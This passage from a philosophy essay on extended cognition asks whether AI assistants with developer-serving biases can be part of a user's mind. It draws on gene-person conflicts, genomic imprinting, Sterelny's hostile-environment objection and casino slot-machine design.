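Still, unlike divergence, Aagaard's examples don't require anyone to benefit. A driver who can no longer find her way without satellite navigation has lost a skill even if nobody gained from the loss. Timms therefore thinks that Aagaard stops short of describing hostile scaffolding, which requires a beneficiary who helped shape the resource. The kind of conflict Aagaard describes is compatible with extension, but he doesn't ask whether it matters if somebody arranged the conflict for profit.

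### Whether moral reasons can decide the matter

Philosophers who accept the embedded view hold that external resources can shape a person's thinking profoundly without being part of her mind. Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, describe a stalemate between this view and the extended view. Both sides can agree about every causal link between Otto and his notebook, so no observation currently shows whether the notebook is part of his mind or a strong influence on it.

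Some defenders of the extended view have tried to break the stalemate with moral reasons. As Cassinadri and Fasoli reconstruct the argument, they assume that we should adopt whichever view is ethically and practically preferable. They then argue that when a person and a tool are closely integrated, the extended view has better moral implications than the embedded view, so we should adopt it even if we have no other good reason to.

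Caroline King applied this strategy to a student called Dana, who can't plan or make decisions without a graphic organiser. King argued that if Dana's thinking takes place only in her neurons, then the more work the organiser does, the less Dana does. She thought this picture marginalises people with learning disabilities, and that we have an ethical reason to prefer the extended view, which credits Dana with the whole achievement. Vold makes a similar case in *Overcoming Deadlock* (2019), adding scientific reasons to the ethical ones. Cassinadri and Fasoli object that King and Vold overlook the skill of handling a tool and monitoring one's use of it, for which a student also deserves credit, and an embedded theorist can praise Dana for that skill.

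Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza have defended the extended view as the more progressive and inclusive of the two. Cassinadri criticised four of their arguments. He held that the extended view has moral implications only when combined with further assumptions, and that for moral purposes we can treat a resource as if it were part of a person without claiming that it is. Farina and Lavazza replied briefly in *Why There Are Still Moral Reasons to Prefer Extended over Embedded* (2022) that they still find the extended view more inclusive and progressive.

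The case of Otto's sponsored notebook supports Cassinadri's side of this exchange, because there are moral reasons both for and against counting the list as part of Otto's mind. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos hold that intentionally damaging an artefact that is properly integrated into someone's cognition is a personal assault, a claim Ruiz Rivera examines in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*. Anyone who wants Otto to have strong protection against the printing firm therefore has a reason to count the list as part of his mind. But if it is part of his mind, the firm can say that Otto chose his bad lunches himself, so anyone who wants to hold the firm responsible for them has a reason to leave the list out. The list cannot be both inside and outside his mind, and we can forbid hidden payments or make the firm compensate him without deciding which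 it is.

The same goes for a moral version of the exclusion argument. There are good reasons not to let a company advertise its assistant as part of the customer's own mind, but those reasons are about advertising and have no bearing on whether the claim is true.

### What remains of the exclusion argument

Serving someone else's objective does not by itself exclude a thing from a person's mind. Inga's recall of the advertised restaurant shows this, at least for anyone who judges what belongs to a mind by its causal role. Philosophers who think that the parts of a mind must have the right function, and that history determines function, can still defend a narrower version of the argument. They can exclude a tendency that a developer selected for an effect other than helping the user think, without excluding the rest of the assistant.

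Slant is easy to separate from content in a notebook, where anyone can tell the order of a list from its entries. A language model uses the same parameters to produce sound answers and slanted ones, and nobody can remove the slant as they could remove a page. But we can distinguish tendencies without finding a separate mechanism for each, as when we say that someone has a good memory for faces and a poor one for names. On this view, an assistant could be part of a user's mind when she works on her tax return but not when she chooses a hotel.

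Another version of the argument needs no theory of functions. A user who learns that her assistant favours hotels that pay may start to check its recommendations, and once she checks them regularly, they no longer meet the condition of automatic endorsement. Her suspicion is what excludes them from her mind, whether or not it is justified. Someone who wrongly believed that hotels were paying for her assistant's recommendations would check them just as carefully, and they would be excluded too.

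## Genes and persons: conflicting interests inside the head

On the narrower version of the exclusion argument, a tendency is not part of a person's mind if a developer selected it for an effect other than helping her think. But natural selection has put similar tendencies inside the head. It favours whatever helps genes spread, which is often but not always good for the person who carries them. Her appetites and fears were shaped this way, yet they are part of her mind if anything is.

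### What a gene's interest is

Genes have no aims, but biologists often write as if they did. Richard Dawkins made the habit famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he asked what a single selfish gene is "trying to do". His claim that genes are trying to increase their numbers was shorthand for saying that the genes whose effects we see today tend to be those that did increase their numbers. In this sense, an outcome is in a gene's interest if variants of the gene that promote it become more common than variants that don't. The health and happiness of the gene's carrier matter to this interest only as far as they help the gene spread.

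A gene can therefore spread while harming the animal that carries it. Spurrett, in *The Extended Cuckoo*, mentions a flour beetle gene called Medea. When a beetle with one copy of the gene breeds, young that don't inherit it die during development. These deaths leave the parents with fewer offspring but make the gene more common. Gardner and Ubeda (2017) write that many such phenomena can be explained only by the interests of the genes, not by what benefits the individual.

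Some biologists and philosophers dislike this way of talking. Brian Charlesworth, a population geneticist, praised Austin Burt and Robert Trivers's *Genes in Conflict* (2006), the first book-length treatment of genes that prosper at the expense of other genes, but complained that genes do not "want" anything. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called thinking in terms of little agents with agendas a trap, because people who start find it hard to stop. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, reply that biologists may ask what they would do if they were a gene, provided they check the answer with a mathematical model.

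One of their own cases shows why the check matters. Patten's model found that effects of X-chromosome genes that help males could spread more easily than those that help females, even though an X chromosome spends two-thirds of its time in females. The result depended on assuming that one copy of a gene does as much in a male as two copies do in a female.

Charlesworth's complaint doesn't affect the comparison with AI assistants, because we can make that comparison without saying that genes want anything. The comparison requires only that some mental processes exist because they helped genes to spread, and that what helped genes to spread is sometimes bad for the person.

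### Stanovich on automatic processes

The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich thinks this is true of much of human psychology. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he takes from Dawkins the distinction between replicators, which pass on their structure through copying, and vehicles, the bodies that house them. In his view, humans exist because they were good vehicles for copying genes. He rejects the common assumption that genes exist to help us reproduce ourselves, because nobody reproduces herself. A child receives half of each parent's genes, and by the fifth generation a descendant's share is one thirty-second.

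A bacterium's genes can determine fairly precisely what it does in given circumstances. Genes can't do this for a long-lived animal in a changing environment. Stanovich compares the problem to operating a robot on Mars, where signals take so long to arrive that engineers have to give the robot general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them by itself. He thinks human brains combine both kinds of control. Fast, automatic processes, which psychologists call System 1, respond to things that mattered to our ancestors' reproduction. Slower analytic reasoning, or System 2, lets people examine their goals and reject some. Stanovich's "rebellion" means using System 2 to overrule automatic processes that serve the genes at the person's expense.

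Reviewers illustrate this with everyday temptations. Prospect's *what drives the human* asks whether it is rational to smoke a cigarette, eat a hamburger or start an affair with an attractive student without working out the long-term consequences. Metapsychology's *The Robot's Rebellion* describes wanting another piece of chocolate cake but, on reflection, wishing one didn't.

The affair is a better example of a conflict between genes and persons than the cake or tobacco, because the man could lose his job and his marriage and still father a child. A taste for sugar and fat helped people to survive when food was scarce, but where food is plentiful, it can make them ill without helping their genes. Tobacco exploits processes in the brain that evolved for other reasons. The cake is still useful for the comparison, because it shows that a process can remain part of someone's mind when it no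 longer benefits her or the genes that built it.

Stanovich judges automatic processes by whether they serve the person's own goals, but not everyone accepts that standard. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, argue that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by methods that mathematicians, economists and philosophers developed for modern problems. They think that, from an evolutionary perspective, these methods measure it against the wrong goals. They may be right if the question is how well the brain does what it evolved to do. But someone who doesn't want to die of heart disease has a reason to refuse the cake, whatever her ancestors needed. The comparison with assistants doesn't depend on whether people are rational.

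According to *Rational distinctions and adaptations* (Over and Evans, 2001), Stanovich and Richard West hold that the main function of System 2 concerns normative rather than evolutionary rationality. But if System 2 mainly serves the person, they need to explain why natural selection produced it. Stanovich can answer, using the Mars robot example, that general intelligence helped genes to spread on the whole, but people can also use it for their own purposes, such as contraception.

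The two systems also don't line up neatly with the two sets of interests. An automatic reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove, which is good for the person. Analytic reasoning can work against her, as Stanovich himself argues in his discussion of memes. These are beliefs and desires that spread from person to person through social influence. According to Prospect, they include memes spread by advertising, which may persuade people to buy branded products. In Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich still defends his sketch, but as a starting point for more nuanced discussion. Even if he is wrong about how the mind divides, it still contains processes that evolved because they spread genes.

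### Conflict among a person's own genes

Stanovich treats a person's genes as if they had a single interest. David Haig, an evolutionary biologist, has spent much of his career on cases in which they don't. His standard example relies on a rule that W. D. Hamilton worked out for help between relatives. A gene that leads its carrier to help a relative tends to spread if

*rB > C*

where *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* the benefit to the relative, both in terms of reproduction, and *r* is their relatedness, here the chance that the relative carries a copy of the same gene through recent common descent.

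Haig imagines a man, Bob, and his half-sibling Maddy, who shares his mother but not his father. Suppose that Bob can help Maddy at a cost of 1 to himself and a benefit of 3 to her. A gene that Bob got from his mother has a one in two chance of being in Maddy as well, so its *rB* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. This is more than the cost, so selection favours helping. A gene from Bob's father has no chance of being in Maddy through this family connection, so its *rB* is 0 and selection opposes helping, however small the cost. If we ignore which parent a gene came from, the chance is one in four and *rB* is 1/4 × 3 = 0.75. This is less than the cost, so selection on the average gene also opposes helping. If the benefit were 5, selection on the average gene would favour helping, but selection on the genes from Bob's father still wouldn't.

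These sums don't measure what is good for Bob. He may be fond of Maddy and glad to help her, in which case helping her serves both his mother's genes and his own wishes. Conflict among genes is therefore different from conflict between genes and the person. But we can't defend the idea that the parts of a mind must all serve the same interests by appealing to the genes that built Bob's brain, because those genes had no common interest in how he treats Maddy.

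Most genes work the same way whichever parent they came from, so selection can act only on their average effect across the two cases. The exception is genomic imprinting, in which marks added to DNA in the mother's ovaries or the father's testes affect how active a gene is in the child. *The contribution of imprinted genes to neurodevelopmental and neuropsychiatric disorders* reports about 200 known imprinted sites.

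The clearest example is a pair of mouse genes with opposing effects on the growth of the foetus. Only the father's copy of *Igf2* is active, and it produces a growth factor that makes the foetus larger. Only the mother's copy of *Igf2r* is active, and it produces a protein that breaks the growth factor down. A larger foetus takes more from its mother and leaves less for her later young, which may have other fathers, so extra growth can benefit the father's genes when it doesn't benefit the mother's. In normal mice the two effects largely cancel out, which Burt and Trivers describe as "precisely what is expected of internal genetic conflict" between evenly matched sides.

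Haig's kinship theory of imprinting is the best supported of thirteen hypotheses, according to *Independent origin of genomic imprinting in placental fish*. But it doesn't fit every imprinted gene.

*Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* (Kennedy and Higginson, 2025) models how such a contest might end. In the model, a mother has two young in succession with different fathers, and the genes in the first affect how much of her resources it takes. The genes from its mother do best if it takes two-thirds, and those from its father do best if it takes everything. Each side can push harder, but pushing risks damaging the body they share. If both sides act at the same time, the first offspring takes between 75% and 80%. This is closer to what suits the mother's genes, which have less to lose because a sibling can use whatever a damaged offspring leaves. Neither side gets exactly what suits it,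 and the contest still puts the body at risk.

Imprinted genes are also active in the brain, and in mice some of them affect how mothers care for their young. Haig has suggested that conflict of this kind might explain why some decisions are hard. A computer designed to maximise reproduction would calculate the best option and choose it, but people agonise. He thinks some of this inner conflict may be real, and reflect "disagreement over ultimate ends between different agents that contribute to mental activity". Trivers claims that "we literally have a paternal self and a maternal self", and that the two are often in conflict.

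The philosopher David Spurrett thinks these conclusions go too far. In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* (2016), he asks us to suppose that the genes a baby inherits from its father make it cry slightly more, because crying gets more out of its mother, and that the genes from its mother make it cry slightly less. The baby will still have one definite tendency to cry, just as it has one definite size. It may cry more or less than would best suit its genes as a whole, but that doesn't make its behaviour inconsistent.

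Spurrett also doubts that conflicting genes would build rival agents in the brain. Separate nerve cells detect heat and cold, but that doesn't make them agents with opposing goals. He allows that genes might favour the growth of one brain system over another because of the behaviour it promotes. The systems would then represent conflicting genetic interests without having been designed as rivals.

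Spurrett's criticism of Trivers makes the comparison with assistants easier to state. On Spurrett's account, the conflict lies in how selection shaped the baby's tendency, and the tendency belongs to the baby. If Trivers were right, we might wonder which of Bob's two selves owned a given desire.

### The precedent argument

We can now state an argument from precedent against the claim that divergence keeps a thing out of a person's mind:

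1. Some appetites, fears and habits of judgement are parts of a person's mind.
2. Natural selection favoured some of these because they helped genes to spread, even where this diverged from the person's interest.
3. So divergence does not by itself exclude a process inside the head from her mind.
4. If it doesn't exclude a process inside the head, it doesn't by itself exclude one outside.
5. So an assistant's divergence from its user's interest does not by itself exclude the assistant from her mind.

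Step 4 applies the parity principle, so anyone who accepts that Otto's notebook is part of his mind needs a reason other than location to treat genes and companies differently.

A defender of the exclusion argument could look for that reason in Millikan's account of functions. On that account, the function of hunger is to get the animal to eat, and the spread of genes is only a further effect. Hunger's function then helps the animal, and the conflict of interest arises only from the further effect. The defender could therefore accept hunger as part of the mind and still exclude an assistant's habit of recommending hotels that pay.

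This reply works for hunger, but it is harder to apply to Spurrett's baby. Suppose that the father's genes add ten minutes of crying a day, and that selection favoured those ten minutes only because they extract more from the mother than is best for her genes. The extra crying might even be bad for the baby, if it exhausts the mother. Few people would say that the distress behind those ten minutes isn't part of the baby's mind while the distress behind the rest of the crying is. The case is hypothetical, since the evidence that imprinting affects crying is weak. But the exclusion argument is about what it takes for something to be part of a mind, so it has to hold for possible cases too.

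Any description of the function broad enough to include the last ten minutes of crying seems likely to include a paid recommendation as well. The defender could insist that the crying is still for getting milk, which the baby uses, but a developer can similarly say that the recommendation is still for helping the user choose a hotel.

### How a company differs from a genome

Once a person exists, her genes can't adjust her appetites to take advantage of changes in her life, such as taking up running or losing her job, whereas a company can read what a user types and adapt the assistant's answers to her. Genes also have no intentions, but people at a company may deliberately make an assistant more persuasive.

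Both differences disappear if we compare the company with manipulative parents. Suppose a couple want their daughter to stay at home and run the family shop, so they raise her to feel guilty about leaving. They watch how she reacts, and when one approach fails they try another. At twenty, she feels guilty whenever she thinks about leaving. Her parents intended this guilt and benefit from it, but it is still a state of her mind, not theirs.

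Monitoring and intention change how we should judge what happened, since we can blame the parents but can't sensibly blame a gene. Monitoring also makes exploitation more efficient, because someone who watches closely can learn what the victim fails to notice. But these are reasons to think that the daughter's mind contains something harmful, put there by people who can be blamed for it.

Another difference is that Inga's genes began to shape her before she had any tastes or plans, whereas the user of an assistant already has both when she installs it. The user can compare what she wanted before with what she wants now, and she may have grounds for complaint if the assistant has moved her away from aims that she still endorses. Someone who dislikes her inborn temper can't make the same comparison, because there was no earlier version of her without it.

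Yet adults acquire new parts of their minds all the time, often through the efforts of people who profit. Inga, for example, remembers a restaurant because she saw it on bus posters. She can object to a change by the standards of her earlier self, but the change still happens in her own mind. This is true even if she feels that a new preference isn't truly hers, just as a smoker's craving is a state of her mind even while she hates and disowns it.

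Companies can revise their products faster than natural selection can change genes, and this difference is harder to dismiss. Natural selection acts over generations, and each small change has to be advantageous before the next can build on it. Spurrett points out in *The Extended Cuckoo* that companies can afford a series of prototypes that don't work. They can also test new versions on some users while the rest continue to bring in money, and they can do this faster than education or regulation can respond.

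Rapid revision makes an assistant's biases harder to manage than a person's own harmful tendencies, even if the biases play the same role in her thinking while they last. Someone who has lived with her temper for thirty years has had time to learn not to write emails when she is hungry, but what she has learned about her assistant's biases may be out of date after the next update.

The daughter in the shop also became harder for her parents to influence once she left, because they could no longer adjust her guilt to suit the week's takings. A company can keep adjusting an assistant for as long as the user relies on it, even after she has stopped checking what it tells her. The precedent of genes doesn't help us decide whether a resource that somebody else can keep altering is stable enough to be part of her mind.

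## The objection that external resources are open to hostile manipulation

A company can keep altering an assistant because it runs on machines that the company controls. Otto's notebook is exposed too, since anybody who finds it can change an entry. The philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny thinks that this exposure distinguishes external resources from memory, because people who rely on resources that others can access have to stay alert to deception. His objection applies to honest assistants as well as biased ones, since somebody could alter either one to work against its user.

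### Signals that others can fake

Sterelny built the objection on an account of how minds evolved. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), he distinguishes environments by how far an animal can rely on the signals it detects. In an informationally transparent environment, the animal can reliably use those signals to decide when to act. In a translucent environment, the signals correspond only loosely to what matters, so a fixed response to a signal often fails. An environment is hostile when other living things with competing interests make the signals unreliable. For example, male fireflies find mates by the flashes of females, but female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes of other species and eat the males that arrive.

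The male's rule takes little processing to follow, but anything that can produce the right flash can control him. Sterelny argues that such deception made it worthwhile for some animals to store information about the world and check one signal against another. Among animals that live in groups, the deceiver may be a member of the same group. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, retells Sterelny's example of a young baboon that sees an adolescent dig up a tuber and screams as if attacked. Her mother drives the adolescent away, and the young baboon gets the tuber. To detect that trick, a baboon would have to consider what another baboon knows and wants.

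Deceivers can also exploit resources outside the body. A web-building spider judges the size and position of its prey from vibrations in the web, and Spurrett describes jumping spiders that take advantage of this. They shake another spider's web in a way that makes a small owner rush out to attack but a large, more dangerous one come only to look. Some creep forward when the wind is moving the web, so that the owner doesn't notice their steps.

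### The need for vigilance

In *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind*, Sterelny (2004) used this account to argue against the extended mind thesis. People use diaries, compasses and sextants in a space that is "common and often contested". By contrast, signals inside the body pass between parts that have evolved to cooperate, and selection has made those signals more reliable, so they need less and less checking. Perception lacks this protection because other agents have reasons to hide, pretend and mislead. Otto has to use perception to read his notebook, so he should treat the notebook as cautiously as other things he sees. Sterelny concludes that such tools don't reduce the brain's work, though philosophers often claim they do, and that the boundary between a mind and its tools is not arbitrary.

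The conflict among Bob's genes casts some doubt on the idea that the body is free of internal conflict. Selection makes a signal between two parts of the body more reliable only if the genes behind both parts gain from its reliability, and imprinted genes don't always benefit from the same things. But nothing suggests that such conflict affects Inga's memory of the museum's address, so Sterelny can keep his contrast between internal and external resources for ordinary memory.

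Parsell explains that the contrast threatens the thesis because a person who uses a resource that others can corrupt has to guard against cheats, and guarding seems to take attention. If she is attending to whether an entry is genuine, she isn't endorsing it automatically, which is one of the trust-and-glue conditions. Parsell accepts that people need to guard against cheats. He compares the first result of a Google search with other sites, and he thinks somebody is more likely to corrupt his diary than his brain.

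Parsell denies, however, that guarding must take attention. If the brain works as a distributed network rather than by manipulating symbols, the guards may be a by-product of how it works. A false entry might then strike Otto as odd because it fits badly with everything else he knows, before he thinks to check it. People can also place guards outside the head. For example, a lock on the notebook would spare Otto some checking. These replies work best against clumsy tampering. Otto would notice an entry that put the museum in Ohio, but probably not a restaurant that had moved from third place on his list to first.

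### Clark's replies

Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, accepts that the world contains deceivers but denies that people treat everything they perceive with suspicion. In experiments on change blindness, people watching a short film often fail to notice when large parts of the scene change while they are attending to something else. Clark thinks they miss the changes because they rely on the scene itself to hold the details instead of memorising them. This lets stage magicians fool them, but magicians are rare, and checking every detail all the time would be wasteful. Clark writes that "the lower the defenses, the closer we approximate to an internal flow", so if a person is easy to deceive through some channel, that may be because she treats it much as she treats her memory.

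The notebook then stops being part of Otto's mind if he grows cautious about it, with or without good reason. Clark compares groundless caution to that of a person who believes aliens are inserting thoughts into her head, and so treats what comes from inside with the caution other people reserve for perception.

Sterelny could answer that the danger itself matters more than how Otto feels about it. Clark replies that no channel is safe from everyone, since a suitably equipped alien could interfere with the signals between nerve cells, and psychologists can already create false memories. In some respects the notebook is safer than Otto's brain. A clever experimenter may lead him to misremember the colour of a car he saw in an accident, but the same trick won't change a colour he has written down. Clark suggests that the relevant standard is an "ecologically normal" level of vulnerability,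 and that people's habits of checking are a good guide to it. If Otto doesn't worry about tricksters who copy his handwriting, perhaps the notebook is as secure as it needs to be.

But people's habits are a good guide only if they have had a chance to learn from their mistakes. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which researchers gave volunteers a list of words to memorise and let them type the words out as an aid. When an extra word later appeared in the list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. Their trust was reasonable, because saved lists don't usually gain words, but their confidence was no evidence that nobody had tampered with this one. AI assistants are so new that nobody knows how vulnerable they normally are, and users who never notice a deception don't learn to be more careful.

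Clark has since written about AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that it is our basic nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that incorporate non-biological resources, and that we should keep this in mind when thinking about the threats and promises of AI. According to a podcast episode on the paper, *Extending minds with generative AI*, he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", a new set of skills for reasoning with the help of AI.

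This advice is hard to reconcile with his account of Otto. Hygiene presumably includes checking some of what an assistant tells its user. By Clark's own test, the assistant's answers would then be part of a careless user's mind but not a careful one's.

People also check their own memories, which makes the conflict less serious. A woman who knows she is bad at names may search her old emails before she greets a client, and hardly anyone would conclude that her memory for names isn't part of her mind. Either the condition of automatic endorsement allows a good deal of checking, or it sets a stricter standard for notebooks than for brains. If it allows checking, a user can accept her assistant's spelling corrections without checking them, check the price of a hotel it recommends before booking, and still count much of what it does as her own thinking.

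Checking can't protect her from every kind of dependence, though. According to New Scientist, Clark is also concerned that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. Unlike brain failures, these can affect many people at once.

### Extended minds as a limiting case

By 2010, Sterelny had become more conciliatory, allowing that the extended mind thesis was not false but describing it as an extreme case of something much more common. People build environments that help them think and inherit others from earlier generations, as young beavers inherit a dam. Biologists call this niche construction. On this view, Otto and his notebook are an unusual example of scaffolding, and a theory built around them will miss most of what matters in human thought.

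Sterelny places resources along three dimensions. *Is mind extended or scaffolded?* (Greenwood, 2015) summarises his view that a resource is a plausible part of a mind when it is highly reliable, when it is individualised and entrenched, and when only one person uses it. *Extended view of the mind*, a reader's notes on Sterelny's paper, illustrates the second dimension with a stick. The stick is individualised if its weight, balance and length suit its owner, and entrenched if she has grown so used to it that another would feel wrong. Most books are interchangeable, but a reader can individualise one by filling its margins with notes.

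Otto's notebook is at the extreme on all three dimensions. A subway map is just as reliable, but it is the same for everyone and thousands of people use it. Sterelny thinks the most important resources are collective, like the map.

Greenwood argues that some extended minds don't meet his criteria, and gives unfamiliar tools and visual processing as examples. She also argues that the most important resources are those that build the brain. One person provides these resources during another's emotional development, and the two influence each other, though not equally. If she is right, an assistant doesn't have to be familiar or exclusive to its user to be part of the user's mind. Her emphasis on mutual influence also fits an assistant better than a notebook, since a personalised assistant and its user adapt to each other.

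Even by Sterelny's criteria, personalisation makes an assistant more like Otto's notebook. An assistant that remembers what its user has told it is individualised, and if she has grown used to its manner, it is also entrenched. Although millions of people use the same model, only she uses her conversations with it. A resource that only one person uses lacks the protection that comes from sharing, which Sterelny relies on when he argues that most resources are fairly safe.

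### Why few people forge subway maps

Sterelny accepts that hostile manipulation of our information sources is a serious danger, but he thinks it arises mainly in "one-on-one high-stakes negotiations", in which someone might, for example, alter Otto's notebook to cheat him. Public resources are harder to exploit. To send one passenger to the wrong station, a saboteur would have to change the maps on the platforms, in the carriages and in print, without knowing which of them she will look at or when. Other passengers would notice, and the saboteur would rarely gain enough to make this worthwhile.

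Sterelny makes the same point with a Monty Python sketch about a malicious Hungarian-English phrasebook, which leads a visitor to announce that his hovercraft is full of eels. He suggests that part of the joke is that the phrasebook's author has nothing to gain, because the author can't know who will use the phrase, where, or with what result.

Redundancy protects passengers and travellers because they can compare several copies or sources. Anonymity protects them because a saboteur doesn't know who will use the resource. They are also protected by the effort it takes to reach one target among many.

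### Hostile scaffolding in the casino

Timms and Spurrett think these protections fail in some places. They call scaffolding hostile if it changes the thinking a task requires of a person, harms her interests by doing so, and benefits some other agent. A confusing calendar that causes mistakes isn't hostile, because nobody gains from the mistakes.

Scaffolding isn't hostile just because someone happens to gain from it. Timms and Spurrett require the beneficiary to be "in the loop", which means having influenced where the resource is or what it is like. Suppose someone spends so long arranging her schedule in an attractive time-management app that a competitor beats her to a contract. The competitor gained by luck, so that gain doesn't make the app hostile scaffolding. It would be hostile scaffolding if the competitor had recommended the app in the hope that it would waste her time.

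Their distinction between shallow and deep scaffolding is one of degree. A jacket hung on the bathroom door handle to remind someone to dress smartly is shallow. A month planner is deeper, because it lets her find two free days in a row by looking for two adjacent empty squares. If she kept each appointment on a separate scrap of paper in a bag, she would have to search the whole bag to find them.

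Deep scaffolding gives a manipulator more opportunities. Spurrett imagines a community that lives by raiding wrecked ships and distributes navigation charts that are accurate except near its own rocks. A navigator who plots a course by drawing a straight line on the chart relies on it for part of the calculation, and the results are correct until a voyage takes him past those rocks.

The real case Timms and Spurrett examine is machine gambling. They don't assume that a visitor to a casino is trying to win, since she may be happy to lose some money for an evening's entertainment. They focus on whether she should go on playing, which she has to decide again and again. Her interests and the casino's can diverge here, because when she stops playing, she stops losing money to the casino.

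Casinos try to influence this decision by tracking players. In the first tracking system, from 1985, players had cards that got a notch for each jackpot, and enough notches earned a reward. Casinos now record every bet, how fast a player presses the buttons, when she takes breaks, and what she eats and drinks. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned to use such records to estimate how much each player could lose, and over how long, and still keep playing. Shortly before a player reached this "pain point", an employee called a Luck Ambassador would bring her a voucher for a meal, a show or more gambling. The plan backfired because players disliked the interruption. Casinos turned to quieter methods, such as sending free credits straight to the player's machine.

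The machines also mislead players about the odds. On an old mechanical slot machine, the spinning reels determine the result, so a player who watches them long enough can estimate her chance of winning. On an electronic machine, a random number generator determines the result before the reels stop to display it. Through a technique called virtual reel mapping, the generator can draw on far more numbers than the visible reel has positions, and the designer decides which numbers correspond to which positions.

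For example, suppose a machine has three reels, each with 10 stopping positions, one of which shows the jackpot symbol. Judging by the reels, a player would expect the jackpot once in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 plays. But for each reel, the generator picks one of 50 numbers, and only one of them matches the jackpot symbol. Her real chance is therefore 1 in 50 × 50 × 50, or 1 in 125,000. The casino can offer a much larger jackpot and still make a profit.

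The same technique produces near misses. Suppose 24 of the other 49 numbers correspond to the two blank positions next to the jackpot symbol. On each reel, the symbol will then stop one place away from where the player needs it 48% of the time, compared with 20% on an honest reel with 10 positions. So the player sees more near misses than on an honest machine, although she is far less likely to win.

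Timms and Spurrett quote the 1984 patent for virtual reel mapping, according to which a machine should be "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it does. Another manufacturer patented a method of showing near misses several times more often than chance would, and its machines took business from competitors in Nevada. The resulting dispute ended in a ban on some kinds of fabricated near miss, but virtual reel mapping still produces them as a by-product. Some machines also have buttons that let players stop the reels. The buttons don't affect the result, but people who use them seem to feel that they do, and play for significantly longer.

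These patents are strong evidence of what the designers intended, but the evidence of how the machines affect players is weaker. Several experiments found that near misses prolong play, but Timms and Spurrett acknowledge that not all researchers accept this. They also report that people become addicted to machines faster than to other forms of gambling, though people prone to addiction may be more likely to choose machines.

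Timms and Spurrett count both player tracking and virtual reels as deep scaffolding, but the reels are the better example. A player who judges her chances from the reels relies on them much as the navigator relies on his chart. The tracking system does a lot of computing to help the casino predict when she will want to stop, but it doesn't take over any part of her reasoning.

Sterelny's protections don't help the slot machine player, because the casino controls the whole building. She can't compare the reels in front of her with a set that isn't misleading. The casino profits from anyone who plays, so it doesn't need to target anyone in particular, but it can still track each player closely. The phrasebook's author, by contrast, never learns what happened to his readers. Timms and Spurrett add that a company no longer needs a building for this kind of control, because people carry phones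 that report where they are and what they do, and the company only has to control what happens within an app.

Spurrett predicts that a method of manipulation will probably be used if it earns more than it costs and whoever would profit from it can find it. The prediction allows for laws and reputation to prevent some manipulation, since both can raise its cost.

### Sterelny's protections and a personalised assistant

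Someone who uses a personalised assistant has some of the passenger's redundancy. If the assistant gives her the wrong address for a museum, she can check the museum's website or ask a rival assistant. Such checks work well for facts that many sources publish, but less well when she asks whether to accept a job, because nobody has published the right answer and two assistants may disagree for innocent reasons. She also has to make the effort to compare, whereas the passenger sees other maps without trying. If she always opens the same assistant, she is more like a navigator with a single chart, who has nothing at hand to check it against.

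Other people who use the same model give her some protection. If it recommended one hotel chain to everybody, some of them would compare their recommendations and complain. Personalisation weakens this protection, because two friends who receive different recommendations will assume the assistant took account of their tastes. A slight bias could then easily go unnoticed.

The user has almost no anonymity left with the company, which receives her question as she asks it and may have a record of her earlier conversations. Using the assistant without an account hides her history but not her question. For example, if she asks where to stay in Lisbon next weekend, the company learns most of what a hotel would want to know.

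It also costs the company very little to target her. A saboteur who wanted to mislead one passenger would have to print false maps and put them up. A language model writes a new answer for each user anyway, so a bias tailored to her costs hardly more than one that is the same for everyone. Small gains from millions of answers add up, so the company doesn't need a rich victim. The risk of lost customers, lawsuits and fines may still deter it, but that depends on whether anybody can detect the bias.

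Sterelny's protections work better against outsiders. A hotel owner could fill web pages with misleading claims, hoping an assistant will read them when it searches. He can't know who will ask or what other pages the assistant will find, so his position is closer to that of the phrasebook's author. The company that runs the assistant is much better placed to manipulate its users. The transport authority has the most control over the subway map, but it wants passengers to reach the right station.

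This shows that a company would have the opportunity to manipulate users, but not that any company does. A company that sells subscriptions to an assistant doesn't usually profit from its customers' losses as a casino does, although companion chatbots are closer to the casino in this respect. Otto's original notebook also lacked the protection of having many users, and it served him well because nobody tried to exploit it.

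### Is vulnerability a reason for exclusion?

Sterelny's objection could mean that a resource is not part of a person's mind if others can easily manipulate it, or only that such a resource is dangerous to rely on. Suppose Otto moves from a quiet village to a city full of swindlers. Nobody touches his notebook, and he uses it as before. The notebook is now at greater risk of tampering, but it would be strange if he had lost his belief about the museum's address by moving. Similarly, Inga would not lose hers if she moved in with a psychologist who was good at planting false memories.

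If a swindler changes the entry to 51st Street, Otto acquires a false belief, just as Inga would acquire a false memory from a hypnotist. Parsell is probably right that a diary is easier to corrupt than a brain, but this is a difference of degree, and the example of the car's colour shows that the brain is sometimes easier to corrupt.

A resource that is constantly altered is harder to count as part of a mind. Suppose somebody changed the museum's address in Otto's notebook every night. He would set off for a different street each day, and we would have little reason to credit him with a standing belief about where the museum is. We would say the same about Inga if her memory of the address changed every night. A standing belief has to last from the time a person acquires it until she uses it. The problem is instability rather than hostility, because someone who kept changing the address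 through carelessness would have the same effect as someone who did it to deceive Otto.

This gives different results for different uses of an assistant. If it has saved a friend's birthday and the date stays the same, the user can have a standing belief about the birthday even though the company updates the model every month. Its hotel recommendations may change with each update, so it is harder to say that she already believes what it will recommend tomorrow. When it helps her work through a problem, it only has to remain stable until she has finished.

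A user who learns that the assistant could be manipulated may become vigilant, and her vigilance can then stop its answers from being part of her mind, as suspicion of paid recommendations can. Sterelny may well be right that she ought to be vigilant, but if she isn't, the answers play the same part in her thinking as they would if nobody could tamper with them.

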